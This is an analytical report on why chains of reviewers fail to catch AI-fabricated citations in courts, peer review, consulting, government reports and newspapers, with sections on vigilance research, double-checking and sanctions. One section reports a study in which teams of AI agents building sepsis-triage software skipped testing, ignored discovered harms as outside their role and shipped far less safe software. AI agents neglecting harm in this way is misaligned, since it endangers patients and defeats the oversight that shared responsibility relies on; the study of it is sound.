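Judges who do find fabrications then lose more time dealing with them. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose docket in Laredo, Texas, is one of the busiest in the country, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found five non-existent cases in one motion and had to research lawyers' misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". So an overloaded judge who suspects one citation has some reason to ignore it and decide the motion on other grounds.

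### Too little time, or too little attention?

A reviewer who lacks time can miss as many errors as one who lacks attention. Suppose a reviewer checks a randomly chosen share c of a brief's citations, and each check of a fabricated citation has a chance d of exposing it. The chance of catching any particular fabrication is then c × d.

A hurried but careful clerk might have time to check only 10 of 30 citations but recognise 90% of the fabrications among those 10. The clerk's chance of catching any given fake is then 1/3 × 0.9, or 30%. A second clerk might check all 30, but so trustingly that they notice only 30% of the fakes, which gives the same chance. Doubling the time available would raise the first clerk's chance to 60% but might not help the second. Better concentration could raise the second clerk's chance to 90%, but the first clerk's to at most 33%.

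Experiments on rare targets suggest that extra time alone does little to help the second kind of reviewer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to weaken the prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped involved temporarily making targets common and giving people feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. The 2025 paper on motivation reports more success, which suggests that the effect depends partly on how much people care about finding the target.

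The two problems are harder to separate in real work, because people decide for themselves how long to spend. The Swedish radiologists became faster with AI support, apparently because they felt less need to look for long. Someone who saw only the 13 seconds might conclude that they were rushed. Pressure also makes people rely more on trust, because someone with too much to do can't check everything, and a well-formatted citation from a respected firm is an obvious thing to leave unchecked.

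Lawyers who file fabrications often blame their deadlines. Charlotin's database includes time pressure as a contributing cause, according to a June 2026 report by the news agency AFP, published by Citizen Digital as *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, was unsympathetic, telling AFP, "Just do your job and read the cases." That is fair advice to a lawyer, who chose the cases and can cite fewer if there isn't time to read 30. A clerk can't control how many cases the parties cite, so following the same advice could take nearly all the time available for the motion.

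Many of the readers in the earlier cases seem to have had time for at least a quick check. More time would probably not have helped LoDuca in *Mata* or the city's local lawyer in *Withers*, because neither expected to find anything wrong. *Lacey* is more mixed, because the lawyers had a tight deadline but each firm also relied on the other to check.

Extra clerks, limits on the number of citations and faster software can help a reviewer who runs out of time, but a reviewer who has stopped expecting errors needs a different kind of task or regular reminders that there are errors to find. A chambers could often tell which problem it has from its research history in Westlaw or Lexis. If a clerk opened the case and still missed a false quotation, the check itself failed. If nobody opened the case, the next question is how many hours the clerk had for the motion.

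## Why do several checks in a row catch less than expected?

Checks in a court are usually not independent, meaning that a reviewer's chance of missing an error depends on what earlier reviewers did. A fabricated citation may have to get past a supervising lawyer, opposing counsel, a law clerk and a judge. If their checks were independent, they would probably miss different errors, so the chain could be reliable even if each reviewer missed many.

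### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of layered checks is the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard causes harm only when the holes in all the slices line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for healthcare quality, uses the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The safeguards include rules for marking left and right on scans, a protocol for signing the correct site when the surgeon first meets the patient, and a check of the medical record in the operating room.

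*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) dates the Swiss cheese model to an evening in 1987, when Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched it on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, which came from the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, later suggested comparing the planes to slices of cheese, and Reason used the comparison in a medical journal in 2000.

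Defence in depth requires many barriers, and according to *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents*, successive barriers should also differ in kind. Different kinds of barrier, such as a moat and a wall, fail for different reasons. But if four busy lawyers read the same brief, they may all miss a fabrication for the same reason.

The simple drawing from 2000 does not show this requirement. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has objected that the model assumes independent barriers and treats the alignment of the holes as partly chance. Hopkins defends the model in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). He accepts that a joint failure is extremely unlikely only if the barriers are independent, and that they often are not, but he thinks this "is not the fault of the model". Reason's fuller 1997 diagram traces the holes to conditions in the organisation, and a single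 bad management decision could weaken several barriers at once.

Hopkins is right about Reason's work as a whole, but Leveson's objection fits the drawing most people know, in which nothing connects the slices. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. A court could use the model to list its checks, but not to work out how many errors will get past them.

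Other critics find the model too vague to guide anyone. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 healthcare quality professionals who considered themselves familiar with it, and only 26 recognised that a person's active error is one of the holes. Asked how to make the system safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and 27 chose adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers and may not represent their profession, but their answers give little support to the worry that the model encourages people to add more checks.

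### The arithmetic of four checks

A made-up example shows how much independence matters. Suppose that four reviewers handle each filing and that each catches 70% of the fabrications that reach them. The chance that all four miss a particular one is:

P(all miss) = P(1st misses) × P(2nd misses, given that the 1st did) × P(3rd misses, given that both did) × P(4th misses, given that all three did)

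If the four checks are independent, each misses 30% of the fabrications that reach it, so the chain lets through 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of all fabrications.

Now suppose that in half of all filings the last three reviewers rely on the first, perhaps because a respected firm signed the brief, and each catch only 10% of the fabrications that reach them. Together, the four reviewers miss 0.3 × 0.9³, or 21.9%, of the fabrications in those filings. If fabrications are equally common in both halves, reviewers miss 11.3% overall, about fourteen times as much as before.

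Part of this increase comes from the later reviewers doing worse. They catch 70% in one half of the filings and 10% in the other, which averages 40%. If they caught 40% in every filing, independently of one another, the chain would let through 0.3 × 0.6³, or 6.5%. The rest of the increase, from 6.5% to 11.3%, occurs because their weak checks all fall on the same filings. A court that multiplied the reviewers' average miss rates would therefore still underestimate how many fabrications get through.

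The same assumptions show what a court would gain from an extra reviewer.

| Arrangement | Fabrications that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent reviewers | 0.8% |
| Four reviewers, with the last three relying on the first in half of the filings | 11.3% |
| The same four, plus a fifth who also relies on the first in those filings | 10.0% |
| The same four, except that one of the last three always checks independently | 4.1% |

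Adding a fifth trusting reviewer hardly helps. If one of the existing reviewers checked everything afresh instead, that would catch almost two thirds of the fabrications that otherwise get through. The exact figures depend on the invented catch rates, but a reviewer who mostly relies on others will never add much.

### What makes reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers can fail together because they use the same source. In the surgery example, if somebody mislabelled the original scan, the surgeon may sign the wrong side and the later check against the record will miss the error. Legal reviewers have the same problem if they compare a proposed order with the brief it came from, or if they all look up case names without reading the cases.

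Trust in an earlier signature has a similar effect, as it did in *Mata* and *Lacey*, and differences in rank can make this worse. Koyama's 2020 review of double-checking in hospitals notes that junior nurses may not correct a senior nurse's mistake, and observers in one of the reviewed studies saw this happen. A law clerk a year out of university who doubts an experienced partner's citation is in much the same position.

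Each reviewer may also leave the work to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 for bystanders in an emergency. A person who would act if alone may do nothing when others could act. People also tend to try less hard in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

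Finally, some errors, such as misstated holdings, are hard for everyone to spot, so even reviewers who never rely on one another will miss the same ones. Suppose that half of the errors are hard, and that each of four reviewers catches 45% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones. Each reviewer still catches 70% of errors on average. But all four miss 9.2% of the hard errors (0.55⁴) and almost none of the easy ones, so 4.6% of all errors get through, more than five times the 0.8% in the first example.

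### Two people watching one machine

Experiments with pairs show that a second person can add little. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The NASA report gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment.

In the experiment, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events that required a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could have caught all twelve errors by checking the gauges and map.

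On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If one person misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%, or fewer than 0.6 of the six. With 48 individuals and 48 pairs, an improvement that large should have been easy to see.

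The second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to do and had to rely on the pilot to press the buttons. This made the comparison harder on the pairs but more realistic, because opposing counsel and law clerks also have other work and can't correct a brief themselves.

The researchers also varied how they trained and prompted crews. Crews that learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions, 2.59 on average against 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Merely telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each one.

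### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient, at least for high-risk drugs such as opioids. Koyama's review found 13 studies that measured how well this works or how often nurses do it. Only three were of good quality. Two of those compared error rates, and only one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking.

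The largest trial in the review, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse seems to have prevented about three in ten errors. This modest figure is uncertain because the researchers learned of some kinds of error only when staff chose to report them.

A later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), helps explain why the benefit is so small. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital and distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose and asking the other to confirm it.

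| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that nurses double-checked | 3,332 fully, of which 36 independently | 416 |
| Odds of an error, relative to doses without a double-check | 0.89 (not significant) | 0.71 (significant) |

Nurses followed the double-checking rule for more than 93% of the doses it covered, but only 1% of those doses received an independent check. The second opinion mostly repeated the first. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

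Optional checks were associated with fewer and less serious errors. One likely reason is that nurses who ask for one are often unsure about something, so the colleague has a reason to look closely. Another is that more careful nurses may ask for more checks. The study cannot separate these explanations because the nurses chose when to ask. It is good evidence against double-checking as this hospital practised it, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether asking a second person to start from scratch works.

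Other studies show how double-checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and approved it. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check. Fewer than half verified the dose, the item they completed most often.

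*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a record that two people completed a check does not mean that they did it independently or with much thought. A hospital that counts signatures would therefore miss most of these lapses. Courts learned in *Withers* that signatures on briefs have the same limitation.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, responded to Koyama with an article titled *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. Its position is reasonable, because a shortage of good studies doesn't prove that a method fails. ISMP also recommends a standardised procedure, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. Its advice is compatible with the evidence from the children's hospital, since a few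 independent checks of the riskiest drugs may well be more useful than thousands of primed ones.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Responsibility can also get lost in a team of AI systems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) could measure this process directly by reading everything each team member had written and rerunning the same task about 30 times.

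In the main experiment, AI agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager gave each of the other eight agents a different part of the work. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

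With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the complete software less often and discovered less harm. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to fix it and tended to treat it as outside their part of the job. When the researchers statistically controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4.

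Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not work either. It usually helped to name one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished software and authority to change any part of it. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably.

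Shared responsibility failed in the experiment, which is the most interesting result for courts because their rules hold every signer responsible for the whole brief. The agents kept to their own parts of the software, much as the city's lawyer did with the opposing brief in *Landberg*. The experiment suggests that giving one person the job of checking may achieve more than reminding everyone of a general duty.

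This evidence is limited. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models. On a second programming task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. The agents also faced a conflict between safety and cost, whereas nobody has to accept a fabricated citation to meet another legitimate goal. They may have stayed within their assigned tasks because developers train models to follow instructions closely, which doesn't explain why a tired lawyer skips a cite-check. Still, the agents had no other cases competing for their time, so a team can apparently neglect a shared duty even when its members are not overworked.

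### When a second reader helps

Double-checking worked much better in a simulation that Koyama rated good quality. The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give either insulin, which required a double-check, or the sedative midazolam, which did not. They planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in each scenario.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Expected from two independent nurses | Caught with a double-check |
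|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 79% | 100% |

The expected figures assume that each nurse is as good as one working alone. The double-check did better than those figures, but the groups were small and the improvement for wrong doses could be chance. Nurses may also take more care with insulin whatever the rules require. Within the double-check group, independent checks caught both planted errors more often than primed checks, which fits the explanation for the disappointing results in the children's hospital.

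In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second finds some cancers that the first missed. In the strictest version, neither sees the other's opinion before recording their own, so neither can save time by trusting the other. A third radiologist or a joint discussion settles any disagreement. The two still miss some of the same cancers, because a very faint tumour is hard for anyone to see and both radiologists know that cancer is rare.

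The second radiologist also has a clear task and produces a separate answer for every image, so a disagreement is visible and somebody has to resolve it. Most later reviewers of a legal brief have no clear task and produce no separate answer. Opposing counsel, the clerk and the judge read it for different purposes, and each can see who signed it. If they find nothing wrong, they seldom record which citations they opened, so the next reader can't tell whether anyone checked them.

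## What happened in review chains outside the courts?

Scientists, consultants, government officials and newspaper editors also rely on later readers to catch an author's mistakes, and fabrications have got past reviewers in all four fields. Science is especially useful for comparison because researchers have estimated how many fabrications are in documents that nobody had complained about. Nobody has made such an estimate for court filings.

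### Peer review

At a large AI conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR, several volunteer reviewers judge whether a paper's methods are sound and its results are new. An area chair weighs their reviews, and the programme chairs oversee the final decisions. Many authors also post a preprint, a version not yet peer-reviewed, on a server such as arXiv, where moderators screen out unsuitable submissions. Reviewers, chairs and moderators have not normally been expected to look up every reference.

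The first reports of fabricated references at these two conferences came from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detection software. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, or about 1%, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which re-analysed the company's data. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

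GPTZero's figures for ICLR 2026 looked much worse. The company scanned 300 submissions and listed 50 that contained a fabricated reference, including some that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10 on average. The 300 were probably not a random sample, because the same rate across the conference's roughly 20,000 submissions would mean more than 3,000 with fabricated references, and GPTZero expected to find only hundreds.

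ICLR's organisers then ran their own check (ICLR, 2026). Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flagged references, and the programme chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let the authors appeal.

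They did not publish a count of those papers, but they rejected only 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) for rule violations of any kind, far below GPTZero's 17%. The true share of papers with fabrications could be higher than 4%, because authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some perhaps to avoid being caught.

Audits found the same problem at other conferences. The organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, checked the final versions of papers accepted for 2026 and reported that more than 100 cited work that does not exist, although reviewers had caught many others earlier. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three series of language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found fabrications in nearly 300, half of them from the most recent conference. The numbers are much smaller in computing education, where *Testing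 Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. But at that field's main American symposium, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

The broadest estimate comes from the audit of 111 million references by Zhao and colleagues. Some genuine references never match a database entry, because the source is obscure or the authors mistyped the title. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, so the researchers attributed the later increase to AI. For example, if 1% of references had failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% failed now, they would count 0.4% as fabricated. Their estimates for August 2025 were:

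| Archive | Contents | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimated that there were about 147,000 fabricated references in these four archives for all of 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few among many real ones, so a reviewer who looked up two or three references would usually have found nothing wrong.

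The audit also estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. This comparison may understate how many fabricated references journals catch, because it excludes papers they rejected over a fake reference. But authors may have removed some of the missing 14.7% themselves, before any reviewer noticed.

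Fabrications were much more common in papers with one author or a small team. Co-authors may be catching some of them, as a lawyer's colleagues are supposed to. But authors who cited non-existent work also had less experience, on average, than others in their field, so small teams may have made more mistakes to begin with.

Reviewers have little time for extra checks. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote more than four reviews each, and submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Some reviewers also hand part of the work to AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML, another large AI conference, rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers, who had to review in return for submitting, had broken its rules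 on AI use. At one higher education journal, the editors themselves co-wrote an editorial with fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

A paper's fate depends heavily on when someone finds the fabrication. ICLR and ACL rejected papers before publishing them, although ACL's chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. NeurIPS learned of its 53 papers after the conference. A post on a statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), asked whether organisers should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and read the NeurIPS board's statement as a sign that NeurIPS's leaders were unsure.

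### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pausing their payments. Deloitte's staff were supposed to check the report, and department officials read it before publication.

Deloitte said in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, that its staff had used AI tools just before delivering the report. They used them for two tasks that seemed clerical: completing a list of sources and some draft citations in the right style, and shortening a summary of a court case. Staff then reviewed the results and caught some errors, but not all.

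Department officials also looked at the footnotes. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released show that on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. Someone had evidently tested the links, which could reveal a mistyped web address, but the citations to invented books and articles had no links to test.

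Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked the department about works by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, who had confirmed that two of the books in the footnotes did not exist. Five days later the newspaper asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a real case about unlawful welfare debts. The report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. It also gave the reference number of an unrelated migration case, a mismatch a lawyer would have found at once by looking up the number.

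After publication, the department's staff checked the references line by line, but inconsistently. They flagged the wrong report number for an ombudsman's investigation in two footnotes but marked the same number as accurate in a third. Their spreadsheet also lists what appear to be Deloitte's replacements. One replaces an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams, about lessons from social security, with a real article by her about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If an article on such a different subject could replace the original, the citation probably never gave the text much support.

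Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. In its September letter, Deloitte said it had told the department the cause of the errors. In a reply that the department also released, a deputy secretary wrote that nobody had told the department that AI was responsible. Deloitte's own accounts are also hard to reconcile. In the September letter, the firm described a review that followed its policies but missed some errors. In an October apology, its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

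The firm repaid its final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Tadros and Karp (2025) noted in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the department replaced the report on its website on 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of Australia. The new version dropped the false quotation and more than a dozen non-existent references but kept the same recommendations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026 but does not list them.

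Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations any more, because AI had done the core analysis. The evidence supports only part of this. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte said the false citations came from the separate clerical step. The citations show that Deloitte's review could let through text that nobody had compared with its sources, which is a good reason to have somebody else check the code analysis, though they don't show that it was wrong.

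### A second Deloitte report

Deloitte also wrote a 526-page plan for staffing the health service in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million. The province published the plan in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist or appeared not to.

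Two of the citations supported claims about money. One claim was that paying health workers to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. The citation named Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, who said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it. The other claim was that recruiting locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, whom the citation listed as an author, said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named. These claims matter because a government could use them to decide how to spend money on recruitment.

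In September, Radio-Canada had reported false citations in another major provincial report, on education, according to CTV News. Despite that warning, the government did not find the false citations in the health plan. After *The Independent*'s story, the province asked Deloitte to review its own work. The firm acknowledged that the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*.

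### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US government commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a 73-page report on children's health with more than 500 sources. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, an article by the news site NOTUS, identified seven that did not appear to exist. Its reporters had searched for the papers, checked the journals' tables of contents and asked the supposed authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, replied that she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety that the commission attributed to her.

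It isn't known who checked the report before publication, but officials had worked on its citations before the story appeared. According to NOTUS, they had posted a version earlier that week with notes in five citations about repairs to links and authors' names. Like the Australian official, they corrected the form of the references but missed the ones that cited nonexistent sources.

Within a day of the story, the government had changed at least 18 citations and replaced all seven of the non-existent ones. Some of the new citations were wrong too. The report now cited a review by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers to support a claim that therapy works better than medication for children, but Cuijpers told NOTUS that his research covered only adults. The report had also cited an invented paper for the claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. The new version dropped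 the figure and cited a real study by Harold Farber, who had been named as the invented paper's author. Farber objected that his study of one insurance programme in Texas could not support a national claim.

The correction in the asthma passage thus replaced an invented source with a misattributed one, which takes longer to detect. The White House called the original problems "formatting issues" and did not confirm that anyone had used AI, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* (2025). It also stopped marking changes in the text as reporters found more errors.

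Similar cases have followed elsewhere. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five in which AI errors embarrassed governments, including South Africa's.

### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times included a 64-page summer guide that recommended books that did not exist. Its author, the freelancer Marco Buscaglia, had used AI and had not checked the results. King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, supplied the guide, and the Philadelphia Inquirer had printed it three days earlier.

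Nobody at the Sun-Times' owner read the guide before it went out. A spokesman told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features, because it assumed that a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. King Features had a strict policy against AI-made content, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, but the policy could not reveal AI use that Buscaglia had not disclosed. K&L Gates' rules on AI had failed in much the same way in *Lacey*, when the fabrications came from another firm.

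Readers found the invented titles within two days, and one posted a photograph of the list on social media. Reporters then found invented experts and quotations elsewhere in the guide, according to eWeek. King Features dismissed Buscaglia. The Sun-Times replaced the section in its electronic edition with a letter to readers and promised to review such inserts in future.

Later cases show that careful editing is not enough either. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) keeps a running list of AI mistakes, including at the New York Times. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum writes that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. Editors who are improving sentences can read a false quotation many times without asking where it came from, much as LoDuca read the *Mata*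 brief for its flow.

### Comparing these chains with the courts

| Chain | Who had a motive to find errors before publication? | Are sources easy to look up? | Who learns of a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Opposing counsel, if there is one | Yes, with a paid database | The parties, though perhaps too late for an appeal |
| Peer review | Nobody in particular | Mostly, but software raises many false alarms | Nobody reliably, after publication |
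| Consulting | The client, in principle | Published works are, private interviews are not | The client, and readers who return to the website |
| Government report | Nobody known | Mostly | Readers who follow the news |
| Newspaper insert | Nobody in particular | Yes | Readers of the electronic edition and the news |

Courts seem to offer a stronger motive to catch fabrications than the other review chains do, because an opposing lawyer can sometimes gain from exposing one before the judge rules. A peer reviewer gets no reward for finding one. The Australian department had paid for an accurate report and eventually got money back, but when its official checked the footnotes, the final report was due within days. In most of these cases, the people with a strong motive to find fabrications were outsiders who could read the document only after publication.

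Those outsiders could often email the supposed author of an invented paper and ask whether they had written it. Reporters did this for the American and Canadian reports, and Crawford's denial helped expose the Australian one. Lawyers seldom have this advantage. An invented court case may name a real judge, as *Varghese* did, but lawyers do not normally ask judges whether they decided a case.

Zhao and colleagues argue that science is probably the best case for looking up sources, because it has large indexes and layers of review, and that the same errors are likely to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings. They offer no data on filings, and the argument seems too pessimistic about invented cases, because court decisions come from a limited set of institutions, while scientific papers can cite almost anything, including foreign books and web pages. In the computing education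 study, for example, a manual check of 464 suspicious references confirmed only 30 as fabricated. The argument is stronger for litigants who can't afford the legal databases, and for misstated holdings, which an index of titles can't reveal.

The other chains do worst at corrections. The judges in *Lacey* and *Withers* rejected the excuse that genuine cases would have supported the same points, but the American report could keep most of its claims with new sources. No outside authority could require those claims to be reconsidered, whereas Georgia's Supreme Court could cancel the order in *Payne* and require a new one. But this power helps only if somebody uses it in time, and *Torres Campos* shows that an appeal court may leave a faulty order in place.

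Two other differences give a court more reason than a conference to check every citation, even if fabrications are equally common in both. An invented precedent can supply the rule that decides a case, whereas many references in a scientific paper only describe earlier work, and the experiment would give the same results without them. A reader can also ignore a bad report or reading list, while a party who ignores a court order risks a penalty.

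Failures in prominent public documents are also easier to learn about. Thousands of people could read the reading list and the children's health report, and reporters had an obvious reason to examine them. An order in an ordinary divorce may have no readers except the parties and their lawyers. The reports and the newspaper guide are single cases that became news, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for consultants, officials or editors. Science does have an error rate, but it shouldn't be applied to court filings, because lawyers and litigants write under different deadlines and use different tools than scientists do.

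## Which measures make the checks catch more?

Most courts first responded to fabrications by punishing the lawyers who filed them. Some have since added certificates, disclosure rules or new routines for their own staff. Nobody seems to have compared courts that adopted such a measure with similar courts that did not, so the evidence for most of these measures is indirect. Researchers have tested automatic citation checkers much more thoroughly, although mostly on errors they created themselves.

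### Sanctions

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, identified 50 federal cases that dealt with AI-invented material under Rule 11. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's costs went as high as $85,567.75, for a lawyer who had misused AI in four related cases. Rodriguez argues that these penalties have failed to deter lawyers, because they filed fabrications in growing numbers after *Mata*.

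That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because lawyers' use of AI was also growing, and the number of cases might have risen faster without sanctions. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out that nobody collects reliable central figures on these penalties, so no one can tell whether larger ones work better.

A rough calculation suggests that the size of the fine is not the main problem. Suppose a lawyer is about to file a ten-citation brief straight from a free chatbot. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the brief has about a 49% chance of containing at least one bad citation. If courts caught half of such briefs and fined each lawyer $5,000, the average fine for skipping the check would be about $1,225. Looking up ten cases takes about ten minutes, or $50 of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour. A fine of just over $200 would therefore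 be enough to persuade a lawyer who knew these odds to check.

Lawyers who skip this check are probably misjudging the risk or assuming that a colleague has done it. News of other lawyers' penalties can correct their view of the risk, but a bigger fine does little to change the assumption about a colleague. Fines are a weaker incentive to look for misstated holdings, because a full cite-check of the same brief takes two hours and costs $600, and courts probably catch far fewer of those errors.

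Some courts have nevertheless increased the penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeal court that made lawyers pay more than $30,000 in fees and fined each of them $15,000. Oregon's Court of Appeals sets fines per infraction, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. Set fines at least make the penalty predictable. But even an immediate threat of punishment does not stop everyone, since the lawyers in *LeTennier* and *Flycatcher* kept citing fake cases after they were caught.

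Rodriguez would also amend Rule 11 to remove the 21 days in which a filer can withdraw a fabrication without penalty, and to let judges award compensation to opponents more freely. Opposing counsel would then have more reason to look for fabrications. But removing the 21-day period would also take away a reason for filers to withdraw a fake case quickly, before a judge relies on it.

Courts could instead penalise lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications. Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal, called it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to punish people whose own submissions are accurate.

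### Certificates and disclosure

Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), case No. SC2026-0673, anyone who signs a court filing on or after 15 June 2026 certifies that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers people without lawyers, and penalties can range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

Under an older part of the same rule, signers vouch for a document's grounds only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualification, so a lawyer who files a fabricated citation appears to break it even if they sincerely trusted the colleague or chatbot that supplied it. It is less clear whether a real case is "accurately cited" if it does not support the point it is cited for.

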